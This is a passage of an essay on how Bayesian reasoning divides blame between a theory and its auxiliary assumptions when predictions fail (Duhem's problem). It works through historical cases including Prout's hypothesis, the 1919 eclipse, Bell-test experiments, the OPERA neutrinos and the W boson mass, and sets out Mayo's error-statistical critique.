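In a crucial experiment, scientists choose a prediction on which a theory and its main rival disagree. If the rival has almost all the belief that the theory lacks, and it predicts the actual result, s is close to 1. Dorling's formulas then become

new odds of T = old odds of T × P(not-H)

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(not-T).

The odds of the more probable assumption now fall by a smaller proportion, as most people would expect. If T has a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6, the odds of T fall to 40 per cent of their old value and the odds of H fall to 10 per cent of theirs.

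A report of a black swan is usually more like this than like the moon. Let H be the assumption that the warden is paying attention, with a probability of 0.99. Suppose that a warden who isn't paying attention writes "black" whatever is on the lake, and that if some swans are black, there is certainly one on this lake. The report then lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.08, about as much as a single warden's report did before, while the probability of H falls only to 0.91. The warden's colleagues blame the theory because its rival, that some swans are black, explains the report at least as well as inattention does.

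The theory can lose even more probability if its rivals predict an exact figure, as general relativity did for Mercury. Suppose that every rival to Newton's theory had predicted the moon's observed acceleration exactly. The probability of E if T is false and H is true would then be 1, while a disturbance to the earth's rotation would still have only a 1 in 20 chance of matching the figure. With Dorling's original priors, Newton's theory would fall from 0.9 to 0.23 and the assumption about the tides would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. So the figure's precision was irrelevant to the failure in the lunar case only because no serious rival could predict it.

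Dorling thinks that rival theories often have the advantage in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism, but they rose. Dorling estimates that most rival theories would have predicted a rise. A defender of Marx could say that workers had more power than Marx assumed, but Marx had to be almost certain that they lacked such power in order to predict a revolution. His auxiliary assumption H therefore had a prior close to 1. Since s is also close to 1, most of the blame falls on the theory.

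Critical Rationalism complains that Dorling's method fails scientists when they most need help, because it protects a theory only if there is no serious rival. This is partly unfair. When there is a rival, the method still gives an answer, often that scientists should give up the theory. But the answer depends heavily on how much they trust the auxiliary. If T has a probability of 0.9 and s is 1, T falls to 0.78 for somebody who gives H a probability of 0.6, and to 0.08 for somebody who gives it 0.99. Supporters of the two theories may well disagree about H too, and then the failed prediction won't make them agree, so they would do better to test H separately.

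### How can a failed prediction help a theory?

So far we have assumed that if H is false, the evidence is equally probable whether or not T is true. This is often reasonable, since an experiment that has gone wrong usually can't help us discriminate between theories. But sometimes how a prediction fails is informative.

Suppose an astronomer uses a new theory to predict the week a comet will return. She thinks the theory is as likely to be true as false, and she is 90 per cent sure of her arithmetic, which is long and difficult. If the theory is true and her arithmetic is wrong, there is an 80 per cent chance that the comet will miss the predicted week by no more than a month. If the theory is false, the comet could come at almost any time.

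| What she learns | Probability if T is true | Probability if T is false | New probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comet came in the predicted week | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| It missed the week by up to a month | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| It missed by more, or never came | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| It missed the week (no further details) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

If she learns only that the comet missed the predicted week, the theory's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.09. If she then learns that it came two weeks late, the probability rises to 0.73, above the original 0.5. The theory could still have failed the test, because a comet that came ten years late would have practically refuted it.

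In general, when the evidence contradicts T and H together,

new odds of T = old odds of T × P(E | T and not-H) / [P(E | not-T and not-H) + P(E | not-T and H) × old odds of H].

The theory gains if the top of this fraction is larger than the bottom. This requires the evidence to be much easier to explain with the theory and a mistaken auxiliary than without the theory. Hal Caswell, a biologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, told Dorling that a theory could gain in this way after applying the 1979 analysis to results in evolutionary biology.

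Dorling's most striking example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, named after Albert Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas. It tested the theory that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If the theory is right, an iron cylinder hanging inside a coil should turn slightly when the current in the coil magnetises it. The cylinder did turn, but the size of the effect differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. (Einstein and de Haas had themselves reported good agreement in 1915. Other physicists found the discrepancy when they repeated the experiment, so in this case the report that favoured the theory was the mistaken one.)

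The calculation was too simple to suspect of error, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would change the result by a factor of 2. Dorling puts the odds of H, the assumption that no mysterious cause was at work, at 1,000 to 1 or more. Even with such high odds on H, the blame need not fall on the theory, because if magnetism has nothing to do with circulating currents, there is hardly any reason for the cylinder to turn as it did, with or without a mysterious cause.

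Dorling does not give a full set of numbers, so suppose the result has a probability of 0.5 if the theory is true and there is a mysterious cause, and 1 in 100,000 if the theory is false. The fraction is then about 0.5/0.01, so the odds of the theory rise fiftyfold. If the theory's probability started at 0.5, it rises to 0.98, while the probability that there is no mysterious cause falls from 0.999 to 0.02.

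This depends on the result being extremely improbable if the theory is false. If that probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the theory's odds would be cut in half. Dorling says that the probability was considerably less than 1 in 1,000 and that physicists accepted the experiment as strong support for the theory. Physicists later used quantum mechanics to explain the factor of 2. Most of iron's magnetism comes from the spin of its electrons, which isn't literally a circulating current, so the theory also needed correcting, even though the failed prediction had supported it.

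### Prout and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English doctor William Prout argued that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. He suggested soon afterwards that all the other elements might be made from hydrogen. Chlorine was a problem for him, because the measurements of the time put its atomic weight at 35.83 times that of hydrogen.

Prout blamed the measurements. He started from the density of muriatic acid gas, now called hydrogen chloride, which Humphry Davy had measured as 1.278 times that of air. He supposed this figure to be "erroneous" in the same proportion as the measured densities of oxygen and nitrogen, and raised it by half a per cent. Chlorine then came out at 36, whereas Davy's original figure gives 35.83. The notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, which reprints Prout's papers, criticise the correction because a vague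 similarity between experiments is a poor reason for changing somebody else's data.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used Dorling's method in 1989 to argue that Prout's response was reasonable. *The Bayesian approach*, a chapter of Alan Chalmers's textbook *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, sets out their main figures. Howson and Urbach give Prout's hypothesis a prior of 0.9, because his supporters were convinced of it, and the accuracy of the measurements a prior of 0.6, because chemists knew that their samples were impure and their results varied. If the hypothesis is false and the measurements are accurate, the digits after the decimal point could be anything, so the probability of getting .83 is 0.01.

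The evidence lowers the probability of Prout's hypothesis to 0.878 and the probability that the measurements are accurate to 0.073. We can reproduce these results by assuming that inaccurate measurements would give the figure of 35.83 with probability 0.02 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. The larger number makes sense because an inaccurate measurement of a whole number may still come fairly close to it.

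These results resemble those for the moon, but the reason for them is different. If Prout was wrong, accurate measurements could easily have given 35.83, so a small value of s does not protect his hypothesis as it did Newton's theory. His hypothesis depends much more on its high prior. Critical Rationalism reports Howson and Urbach's results for a prior of 0.7, which are in the second row below. The last three rows use the same likelihoods with other priors.

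| Prior of Prout's hypothesis | Prior of accurate measurements | Posterior of Prout's hypothesis | Posterior of accurate measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

Howson and Urbach say that not much depends on the exact numbers, as long as they reflect the attitudes of Prout's supporters. That seems right for his supporters. But Critical Rationalism points out that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical, and someone who gives Prout's hypothesis a prior of 0.3 should end up trusting the measurements more than the hypothesis.

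Critical Rationalism also objects that chemists had found the nearly whole numbers with the same sort of equipment that gave 35.83 for chlorine. If the measurements were good enough to support Prout's hypothesis, they should have been good enough to count against it. This objection seems to challenge the assumption that the hypothesis and the accuracy of the measurements are independent. Dropping that assumption makes little difference here, since the probability of Prout's hypothesis falls only to 0.86 even if the two are as closely linked as priors of 0.9 and 0.6 allow. The objection is stronger against the prior of 0.9. According to the notes in *Elements and Atoms*, an error of 1 per cent in one of Prout's analyses would put potassium anywhere from 39 to 41 times the weight of hydrogen. Such data could hardly show that the true value was a whole number, so it is hard to see what justified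 his supporters' confidence.

Chemists responded by measuring atomic weights more carefully. The Scottish chemist Thomas Thomson got results that supported Prout, but they were so badly flawed that the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius thought it kindest to ignore them. Jean Servais Stas also hoped to vindicate Prout, but in 1860 he reported that the weights were not whole multiples of hydrogen's. The last row of the table shows roughly why better measurements mattered. Once chemists are 99 per cent sure of their methods, a weight like 35.83 lowers the probability of Prout's hypothesis to 0.15, even if it started at 0.9.

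Chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom, with masses close to 35 and 37. The Linda Hall Library judges that Prout was nearly right if his main idea was that all atoms contain the same smaller units in different numbers. But chlorine's average weight is about 35.2 times that of hydrogen (35.45 on the modern scale), so his claim about whole multiples was false. The measured figure of 35.83 was also wrong. Howson and Urbach's calculation gives a probability of only 5 per cent to this combination, in which both the hypothesis and the measurements were at fault.

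## What follows when experiments contradict each other?

Chemists settled the dispute over Prout's hypothesis by measuring atomic weights more carefully. But a new measurement can contradict an old one without showing which is wrong. Physicists have faced this problem several times when a measurement seemed to count against an important theory. They have often blamed the measurement, sometimes with good evidence of a fault and sometimes only because of the disagreement.

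### Three telescopes and an eclipse

General relativity predicts that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc. If light has weight but space is not curved, it should bend by half as much, 0.87 seconds. Astronomers called this the Newtonian prediction, although Einstein had made it before he completed his theory. To test the two predictions, they photographed the stars near the sun during the total eclipse of 29 May 1919 and compared their positions with those in night-time photographs of the same stars.

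Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Eddington and a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, took one to Principe, an island off West Africa. The table gives the original results in seconds of arc, with the standard deviations used in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020). The last column gives the results of a re-measurement in the late 1970s, described in *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007).

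| Telescope | Usable eclipse plates | Original result | Re-measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic (wide-field) | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | none (plates lost) |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52, no error stated | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The astronomers' main figure from the Sobral astrographic telescope was 0.93, close to the Newtonian prediction. The 4-inch telescope's result was more than six standard deviations from that prediction and 1.3 from Einstein's. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, discarded the astrographic result, and in November he and Eddington announced that the observations supported Einstein.

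Dorling argues that this was good Bayesian reasoning. The two Sobral results contradict each other, so at least one telescope must have gone wrong. The odds of Einstein's theory against Newton's then depend on how likely a fault was to produce this pair of results under each theory.

According to Dorling, the astronomers thought that the sun's heat could have distorted the larger telescope's mirror and made a full deflection look like a half. They could not think of a similar fault in the smaller telescope that would make a half deflection look like a full one. Dorling gives no figures, but suppose the first kind of error has a probability of 1 in 10 and the second 1 in 1,000. The odds of Einstein's theory then rise a hundredfold, even though the two telescopes seemed to support opposite sides.

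The general argument is sound, but Dorling gets some of the details wrong. He calls the astrographic telescope "slightly larger", but it had a 13-inch lens. He also leaves out Principe and writes as if the mirrors were part of the telescopes. Both telescopes formed images with lenses, and a separate moving mirror reflected the sky into each.

His most important mistake is to say that there was no direct evidence of a distorted mirror at the time. The observers had noticed in Brazil that the astrographic star images were "diffused and apparently out of focus". The same telescope, without any adjustment, took sharp photographs that evening and again in July. Kennefick adds that Dyson mentioned the problem at a meeting in June, and that his staff at Greenwich only started measuring the plates in September. So the astronomers had reason to doubt this telescope before they knew which theory its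 plates would favour.

The deflection probably came out at about half the expected size because of the scale of the photographs, as blurring alone does not explain it. If a telescope's magnification changes slightly between the eclipse and the comparison photographs, the stars shift outwards or inwards on the plate, which can look like bending. Astronomers can tell the two effects apart because bending is greatest near the sun and the shift from magnification is greatest far from it. But the Greenwich team measured the blurred plates in only one direction, which made this much harder. They published two figures for the deflection, 0.93 arcseconds if the scale had changed as much as they calculated and 1.52 if the heat had only blurred the images.

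The re-measurement used both directions and gave 1.55, so Kennefick thinks the original calculation probably exaggerated the change of scale. This differs from Dorling's explanation, in which the mirror moved the images to where Newton's theory would put them.

In 1980 John Earman and Clark Glymour suggested that Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity had influenced the choice of data. Kennefick found evidence against this in letters and worksheets. Dyson, who chose the data, had been sceptical of the theory and wrote that the result was "contrary to my expectations". In his first draft he averaged the two Sobral results to get 1.83, close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to improve the agreement by adding a result that disagreed.

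Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also found that leaving out the astrographic plates hardly changed the weighted average, which is 1.93 without them and 1.90 with them. Earman and Glymour had treated the scatter among those plates as if it were the whole uncertainty, which gives the plates too much weight. Even on that assumption, the average is 1.82, closer to Einstein's prediction than either of the other averages.

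Popper lets scientists reject a testable result only on the basis of counter-experiments. The sharp night-time photographs partly met this requirement, because they showed that the telescope had behaved differently during the eclipse. But they did not show that the 4-inch telescope was free of faults.

A Bayesian can calculate how much this matters. If the errors followed the usual bell curve, the 4-inch result would be about 80 million times as probable on Einstein's prediction as on the Newtonian one. But if there was one chance in a thousand of an unsuspected fault that would have produced a figure near 1.98 whichever theory was true, the result could raise the odds of Einstein's theory by a factor of only about a thousand. On either view, it made sense to repeat the test with other telescopes. Astronomers did so at the eclipse of 1922, and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody note that Dyson accepted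 only then that the 1919 results contained no hidden systematic error.

### Why did physicists believe the less trusted apparatus?

Dorling's other example concerns quantum theory, which predicts that measurements on two particles with a common origin can show surprisingly strong correlations. Its rivals here were local hidden-variable theories, in which each particle carries properties that settle its results in advance, and a measurement on one particle cannot influence the other at a distance. The physicist John Bell had derived a limit on how strong the correlations could be if any such theory was true.

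In Dorling's account, Richard Holt looked for correlations beyond this limit and did not find them, which counted against quantum theory. John Clauser examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it and got the same result when he used it. Clauser then found the stronger correlations with an apparatus that differed only in details that seemed unimportant. Both men decided that quantum theory was right and that Holt's design had some unexplained fault. (Dorling does not mention that Clauser and Stuart Freedman had already published a result in favour of quantum theory in 1972.)

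Dorling chose his numbers to make this outcome as surprising as possible, though he suspected they were not far from the truth. He supposed that both physicists initially gave quantum theory a probability of 0.45 and local hidden-variable theories 0.55. He also supposed that they were 80 per cent confident that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to detect the stronger correlations, but only 50 per cent confident that Clauser's was.

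If quantum theory is true and Holt's apparatus is sensitive, Holt's result cannot occur. It is certain in every other case, because an insensitive apparatus would hide the correlations even if they existed. Holt's result is therefore five times as probable if quantum theory is false as if it is true, so the probability that quantum theory is true falls to 0.14.

The result also lowers confidence in Holt's apparatus from 0.8 to 0.69, even though it agrees with what he expected. An insensitive apparatus was certain to give this result, while a sensitive one would give it only if quantum theory was false. Dorling suggests that Holt did not publish because he would still have thought there was a 31 per cent chance that his apparatus was not sensitive enough.

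Clauser's first results then favour quantum theory. Such correlations would have a 1 per cent chance of appearing by luck if they were not real or his apparatus could not detect them. If quantum theory is true, and the apparatus had a 0.5 probability of being able to detect the correlations, the probability of his result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. If quantum theory is false, the probability is 0.01. The result therefore multiplies the odds of quantum theory by 50.5, which raises its probability from 0.14 to 0.89.

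| Quantum theory | Holt's apparatus | At the start | After Holt's result | After both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sensitive | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Not sensitive | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| False | Sensitive | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| False | Not sensitive | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Dorling says that confidence in Holt's apparatus ends up at about 7 per cent, but his inputs give 8.6 per cent. Multiplying the starting probability in each of the last three rows by the probability of both results gives 0.04545, 0.0044 and 0.0011. These add up to 0.05095, and 0.0044/0.05095 is 0.086. Confidence in Clauser's apparatus rises from 50 to 94 per cent.

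The second experiment outweighs the first because a poor apparatus can easily miss a correlation but seldom creates one. This assumption matters more than the physicists' initial confidence in either design. If an unsatisfactory version of Clauser's apparatus had a 20 per cent chance of producing the correlations spuriously, instead of 1 per cent, the probability of quantum theory would have risen only to 0.48, and the two physicists would still have been undecided.

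Popper's requirement that an effect be reproducible would not have settled the matter. Holt's result was reproducible in one sense, since Clauser obtained it too, but with the same apparatus. Popper's advice to test a result in different ways was more useful, because following it would have led the physicists to build a different apparatus. Once the two experiments disagreed, his rules would have called for more tests but given the physicists no way to decide which result to prefer in the meantime. They can decide using Dorling's calculation, provided they can estimate what results a faulty apparatus would produce. Many later experiments have agreed with quantum theory.

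### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy published a result that they found hard to believe. They had measured neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, after a journey of 730 kilometres from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, which would make them faster than light by about one part in 40,000. This conflicted with special relativity.

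The team gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Combined, these are about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from the speed of light. If the team had estimated the errors correctly, chance would produce a deviation that large only about twice in a billion experiments. But this probability did not account for faults that nobody had noticed, and the team asked other physicists to help look for one.

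One suspected source of error was the pulses of particles at CERN, which lasted about 10,000 nanoseconds. The team couldn't tell when in a pulse a particular neutrino had set out, so it had to compare the overall shape of the pulses with the pattern of arrivals. That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses, and twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the pulses, but not a fault in the detector's timing system, which the team had used both times.

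A star that astronomers saw explode in 1987 also provided evidence against the OPERA result. Neutrinos from the explosion travelled for some 160,000 years and arrived about three hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before it. Someone who believed the OPERA result could reply that those neutrinos might have been slower because they had much less energy, but this required an extra assumption.

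The team found two faults early in 2012. A fibre-optic cable was not plugged in properly, so the time signal from GPS satellites reached the detector's main clock late. This made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 nanoseconds too early. The clock was also running at slightly the wrong rate, which partly cancelled the first error.

Researchers checked the explanation with particles from cosmic rays that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. OPERA's timing had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and returned to normal when the team fixed the cable at the end of 2011. This evidence did not involve neutrinos from CERN, so it did not depend on whether they could travel faster than light. In March 2012 another experiment at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, reported seven neutrinos from CERN that had travelled at about the speed of light. After correcting for both faults, OPERA found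 an early arrival of only 6.5 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 11.

In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, a result later traced mainly to a loose cable. Before the fault was found, Popper's rules would have advised physicists neither to reject relativity nor to dismiss the report. The team could repeat the effect, but no other group had obtained it, and the hypothesis that neutrinos travel faster than light needed tests of its own before it could falsify relativity. Physicists also could not simply assume that the team had made a mistake. They had to look for one or repeat the measurement elsewhere.

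A Bayesian would have given similar advice, for the same reason that Jaynes doubted Mrs Stewart's telepathy. Suppose physicists had put the probability that neutrinos travel this much faster than light at one in a million, and the probability of a hidden timing fault of about this size at one in a thousand. After the result, the fault would still be a thousand times as probable as the faster neutrinos. The short pulses did not change this ratio, but an experiment with its own timing equipment could.

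These probabilities are illustrative, and someone less confident in relativity would choose different ones. But even someone who thought faster-than-light neutrinos were a hundred times more probable would still have considered a fault ten times more likely.

### The W boson, with no loose cable

Nobody has yet found a comparable fault behind a surprising measurement of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, predicts this mass from other measured quantities. *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026) gives the prediction as 80,357 ± 6 MeV, a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass.

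In April 2022 the CDF collaboration, which had worked at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, reported a W boson mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. This differs from the Standard Model (SM) prediction by less than 0.1 per cent, but the difference is about seven times the combined uncertainty. CDF's measurement was also more precise than the average of all earlier measurements. Within days the physicist Tommaso Dorigo (2022) answered "No" to the question in the title of his article, *Is The CDF W Mass Measurement A Nail In The SM Coffin?*

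Errors could have entered at many points. At a collider like the Tevatron, physicists study W bosons that decay into a neutrino and either an electron or a similar particle called a muon. The neutrino escapes detection, so they cannot calculate the W boson's mass from a single decay. They simulate many decays for different possible masses and find which simulation best matches the data. The simulations require assumptions about the detector and about how the particles inside a proton share its momentum.

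The two most precise measurements since then came from ATLAS and CMS, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The table gives the published results in MeV and the world average, as Grünewald and colleagues list them.

| Source | Mass of the W boson |
|---|---|
| LEP (four experiments combined) | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
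| World average, May 2026 (without CDF) | 80,362.5 ± 7.7 |
| CDF | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 ± 6 |

The average comes from a working group that includes experts from CDF. The group adjusted the measurements to common theoretical assumptions and calculated how often such measurements would disagree this much if all the stated uncertainties were right. In May 2026 the result was 0.06 per cent with CDF and 96.9 per cent without it. The group left CDF out, and the resulting average is within one standard deviation of the Standard Model's prediction.

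*The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) gives CDF's result as 80,432 ± 16 after the adjustment. The mass hardly changes, but the uncertainty is much larger, so the conflict with the Standard Model shrinks from about seven standard deviations to about 4.4. CDF still differs from the other measurements by almost four standard deviations, so the choice of theoretical assumptions does not explain the disagreement.

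CDF's own earlier result does not show the cause either. In 2012 the collaboration reported 80,387 ± 19 from about a quarter of the data. Its improved methods later raised that figure by 13.5, less than a third of the difference between the old and new results. The rest must come mainly from the additional data and may be partly chance.

Physicists sometimes deal with conflicting measurements by keeping them all and increasing the uncertainty of the average, which spreads the blame among the experiments. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) notes that doing so would considerably reduce the conflict between CDF's W boson mass and the Standard Model, but it leaves CDF out because CMS has similar precision and agrees with the older average. Grünewald and colleagues do increase the uncertainty for the W boson's width, where three results disagree mildly. The different treatment seems reasonable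 to me because none of the three widths is an obvious outlier, whereas CDF's mass measurement is far from the other five, which agree closely.

Under Popper's rules, physicists should have waited in 2022, because only one experiment had found the effect. By 2026 they had counter-experiments, so the rules allow them to set CDF's result aside even though they cannot say what went wrong. The working group also had a better reason to exclude the result than protecting the Standard Model, because the group compared the measurements with one another and not with the theory's prediction.

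Still, physicists do prefer the theory. According to IFLScience's *Physicists express huge relief as W boson mass matches expectations*, Kenneth Long of CMS called the new measurement "just a huge relief". Physicists who are relieved by a result may check it less carefully for mistakes, so CMS's measurement deserves as much scrutiny as CDF's.

A Bayesian mainly compares how many separate faults each explanation needs. Suppose the true mass is either near the Standard Model's prediction or near CDF's figure, and that each experiment has a 1 in 200 chance of a fault that would make it report the wrong one. Only CDF has to be at fault if the Standard Model's figure is right, but ATLAS and CMS must both be at fault if CDF's is. If faults are independent, the three results multiply the odds in favor of the Standard Model's figure by about 200.

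If one mistake could make both ATLAS and CMS wrong, and its probability were also 1 in 200, their results would only cancel CDF's, leaving the odds where they were before the three measurements. Such a mistake is possible, because both experiments rely mainly on the momentum of the electron or muon. But D0 and LEP also measured lower values than CDF. D0 used the same collider as CDF, and LEP collided electrons with positrons rather than using protons. If CDF is right, D0's result is about 2.2 standard deviations too low and LEP's about 1.7. Neither is decisive, but both make it harder to attribute the disagreement to a mistake that affects only ATLAS and CMS.

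Physicists can also test for shared theoretical mistakes more directly. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes a method in which they first correct the data for detector effects, then use a theory to infer the mass. Others can later change the theoretical assumptions without repeating the correction. LHCb has tried this on two weeks of data from 2017 as a demonstration, not to replace its main result. If the mass stays near 80,360 under different assumptions, a shared theoretical error is less likely. That would strengthen the case against CDF's figure, but finding out what went wrong would probably still require re-examining CDF's data and methods.

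## Is the Bayesian division of blame a solution or only a description?

The W boson calculation gave different answers depending on whether ATLAS and CMS could have made the same mistake, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which assumption to make. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks this sort of weakness is fatal to the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem.

### Dorling's homework

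Mayo compares Dorling's method to a homework assignment. The Bayesian takes a case in which scientists blamed one assumption rather than another, and looks for probabilities that yield the same verdict under Bayes' theorem. But Duhem's problem is to find out which assumption is false, and Mayo denies that a scientist's prior opinions can show that.

She points out that anyone can choose probabilities that put the blame on the theory instead. If we exchange the roles of Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption about the earth's rotation in Dorling's figures for the moon, the probability of the auxiliary falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and that of Newton's theory falls from 0.6 to 0.003. A scientist with these opinions would obey Bayes' theorem just as much as Dorling's scientist does.

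Mayo also describes the original case without probabilities. There was a lot of evidence for the theory, but hardly more evidence for the auxiliary than against it. Nobody could plausibly explain the result unless the auxiliary was false. Anyone who knew this would suspect the auxiliary. In her view, the Bayesian version merely adds "the scientist believes that" to the start of each statement, and the scientist's beliefs may be unfounded.

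She also doubts particular numbers. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for the catch-all, which covers all the theory's rivals, known and unknown. The philosopher Abner Shimony had advised giving fairly low priors to the hypotheses under test, to leave more probability for the catch-all. Dorling's likelihoods are even stranger. He estimates one by asking what odds a typical non-Newtonian would have accepted on the size of the moon's acceleration before anyone had discovered the acceleration. Mayo says she has no idea what those odds would be.

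### Testing the excuse

Mayo's alternative is error statistics, in which probability measures how often a procedure would lead us to a wrong conclusion, not how strongly we should believe a hypothesis. Its central idea is the severe test, which a hypothesis passes if the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, uses the example of a study that finds more lung cancer among people exposed to some treatment than among unexposed people. If chance alone would produce so large an excess in only 1 per cent of such studies, the hypothesis that the treatment increases the risk has passed a severe test. The 1 per cent is the probability of a false alarm if the treatment is harmless, not the probability that the treatment is harmless.

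Now suppose the study finds no excess. A researcher who is convinced of the danger might search the records, discover that the exposed group took more vitamins, and conclude that the vitamins hid the harm. This explanation fits the data, but it has not passed a severe test, because such a search would quite likely turn up some difference of this kind even if the treatment were harmless.

The same reasoning applies when a prediction from a theory and an auxiliary fails. For Mayo, the failure does not count against the theory until scientists have ruled out an error in the auxiliary, using tests that would probably have found one. Otherwise they would often blame a true theory for an error in its auxiliary. The failure alone does not show that the auxiliary is false either, because that claim must pass its own severe test.

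Mayo's most telling criticism of Dorling is that he blames the auxiliary too confidently. His calculation reduces the probability that the tides are negligible to 0.003. Mayo thinks the failed prediction showed at most that astronomers didn't know enough to blame Newton's theory. They needed separate evidence to blame the earth's rotation. For instance, a slowing earth should make the sun and planets seem to speed up as well as the moon, and astronomers later found that they do.

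Duhem had compared the physicist to a doctor who cannot dissect the patient. Mayo accepts the comparison but argues that a doctor can test for strep throat without dissecting anyone, listing every other illness that might cause the symptoms, or estimating how probable each one is. In a Bayesian calculation, by contrast, all the explanations share what she calls a single "probability pie", so the probability of each depends on the probabilities of the others.

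Scientists can also test whether a suspected cause could produce the result. After the 1919 eclipse, defenders of Newton's law proposed several other causes for the bending of starlight. Anderson, one of these defenders, suggested that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics answered that this would have required a large drop in temperature, which nobody had observed, and that even under different conditions the effect would have been far too small.

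The physicist Oliver Lodge had a more personal reason for defending Newtonian physics, because he believed he could communicate with his dead son through the ether. Mayo argues that Lodge had the sort of priors that would make a Bayesian almost certain that something other than gravity had bent the light. But other scientists did not treat the strength of his conviction as evidence. They spent about three years arguing over whether particular causes could have produced the observed effect.

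A Bayesian can explain most of this. Nobody else had to share Lodge's priors, and Lodge would have had to take the temperature records into account. But if his priors were extreme enough, a Bayesian who accepts any coherent priors would have to call him rational for blaming an unknown cause before he had any evidence of one. Mayo would not call that rational, and she seems right.

Bayesians, in turn, object with good reason that severity ignores how rare the reported thing is. Suppose a warden reports a black swan on 90 per cent of the lakes that have one and on 1 per cent of the lakes that don't. When he reports one, the claim that the lake has a black swan passes a fairly severe test, because he would report none on 99 per cent of lakes without one. But if only one lake in 10,000 has a black swan, about 99 per cent of such reports are false.

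Mayo allows prior probabilities when the truth of a hypothesis is like the outcome of a random draw, as with a hypothesis about a lake picked at random. She denies that Newton's theory is like this. That is fair, because nobody drew our universe from a collection in which 90 per cent obey Newton. But most surprising claims about nature turn out to be mistaken, and scientists would be unwise to ignore this just because they can't give an exact proportion.

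Neither side thought the other had solved the problem. In a reply to Howson, Mayo (1997) complained that he had restated his commitment to Bayesianism without explaining how it shows which hypothesis scientists are warranted in blaming. Wheeler responded to Mayo in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem* that nobody has a well-developed solution, and argued that Mayo's wider account of experimental knowledge depends on the solution she proposed.

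### Does it help that the result is robust?

Dorling wanted historians to make their best guesses about what scientists believed before calculating where the blame would fall, rather than choose numbers that gave the desired answer. The general result should then hold for any values within the guesses' range of uncertainty. He thought that scientists would have given the auxiliary a probability between just under one half and 0.99, and that his conclusion held throughout that range. Even when he swapped the priors of the theory and the auxiliary, most of the blame fell on the auxiliary.

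This answers anyone who suspects that Dorling needed exactly 0.9 and 0.6, but it does not answer Mayo's reversal, because she swaps the likelihoods as well as the priors. In her version, a disturbance of the earth's rotation would hardly ever produce the observed acceleration, while a false theory of gravity would do so fifty times as often. The disagreement is therefore about the share of rival theories that could explain the acceleration, which Dorling put at 1/50.

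He based that figure on an argument from physics that anybody can check: most rivals to Newton's theory did not predict a long-term acceleration either. A scientist who held the reversed opinions would have to explain what was wrong with this argument. So Bayesians are not free to choose any numbers they like, but the restriction comes from arguments like this one rather than from Bayes' theorem.

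The philosopher John Earman called Dorling's treatment a "highly qualified success for Bayesianism". As Mayo reads him, Earman agreed that the treatment does not solve Duhem's problem but still found it an "illuminating representation" of the problem. Mayo thinks Duhem's own statement of the problem was clear enough.

I think Earman is right. Dorling's algebra showed how much his verdict depends on the 1/50, so someone who doubts the verdict knows which number to investigate. The algebra therefore does more than redescribe what scientists already believed, though it does not establish whether the 1/50 is correct.

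### Newstein and the effect of the refutation alone

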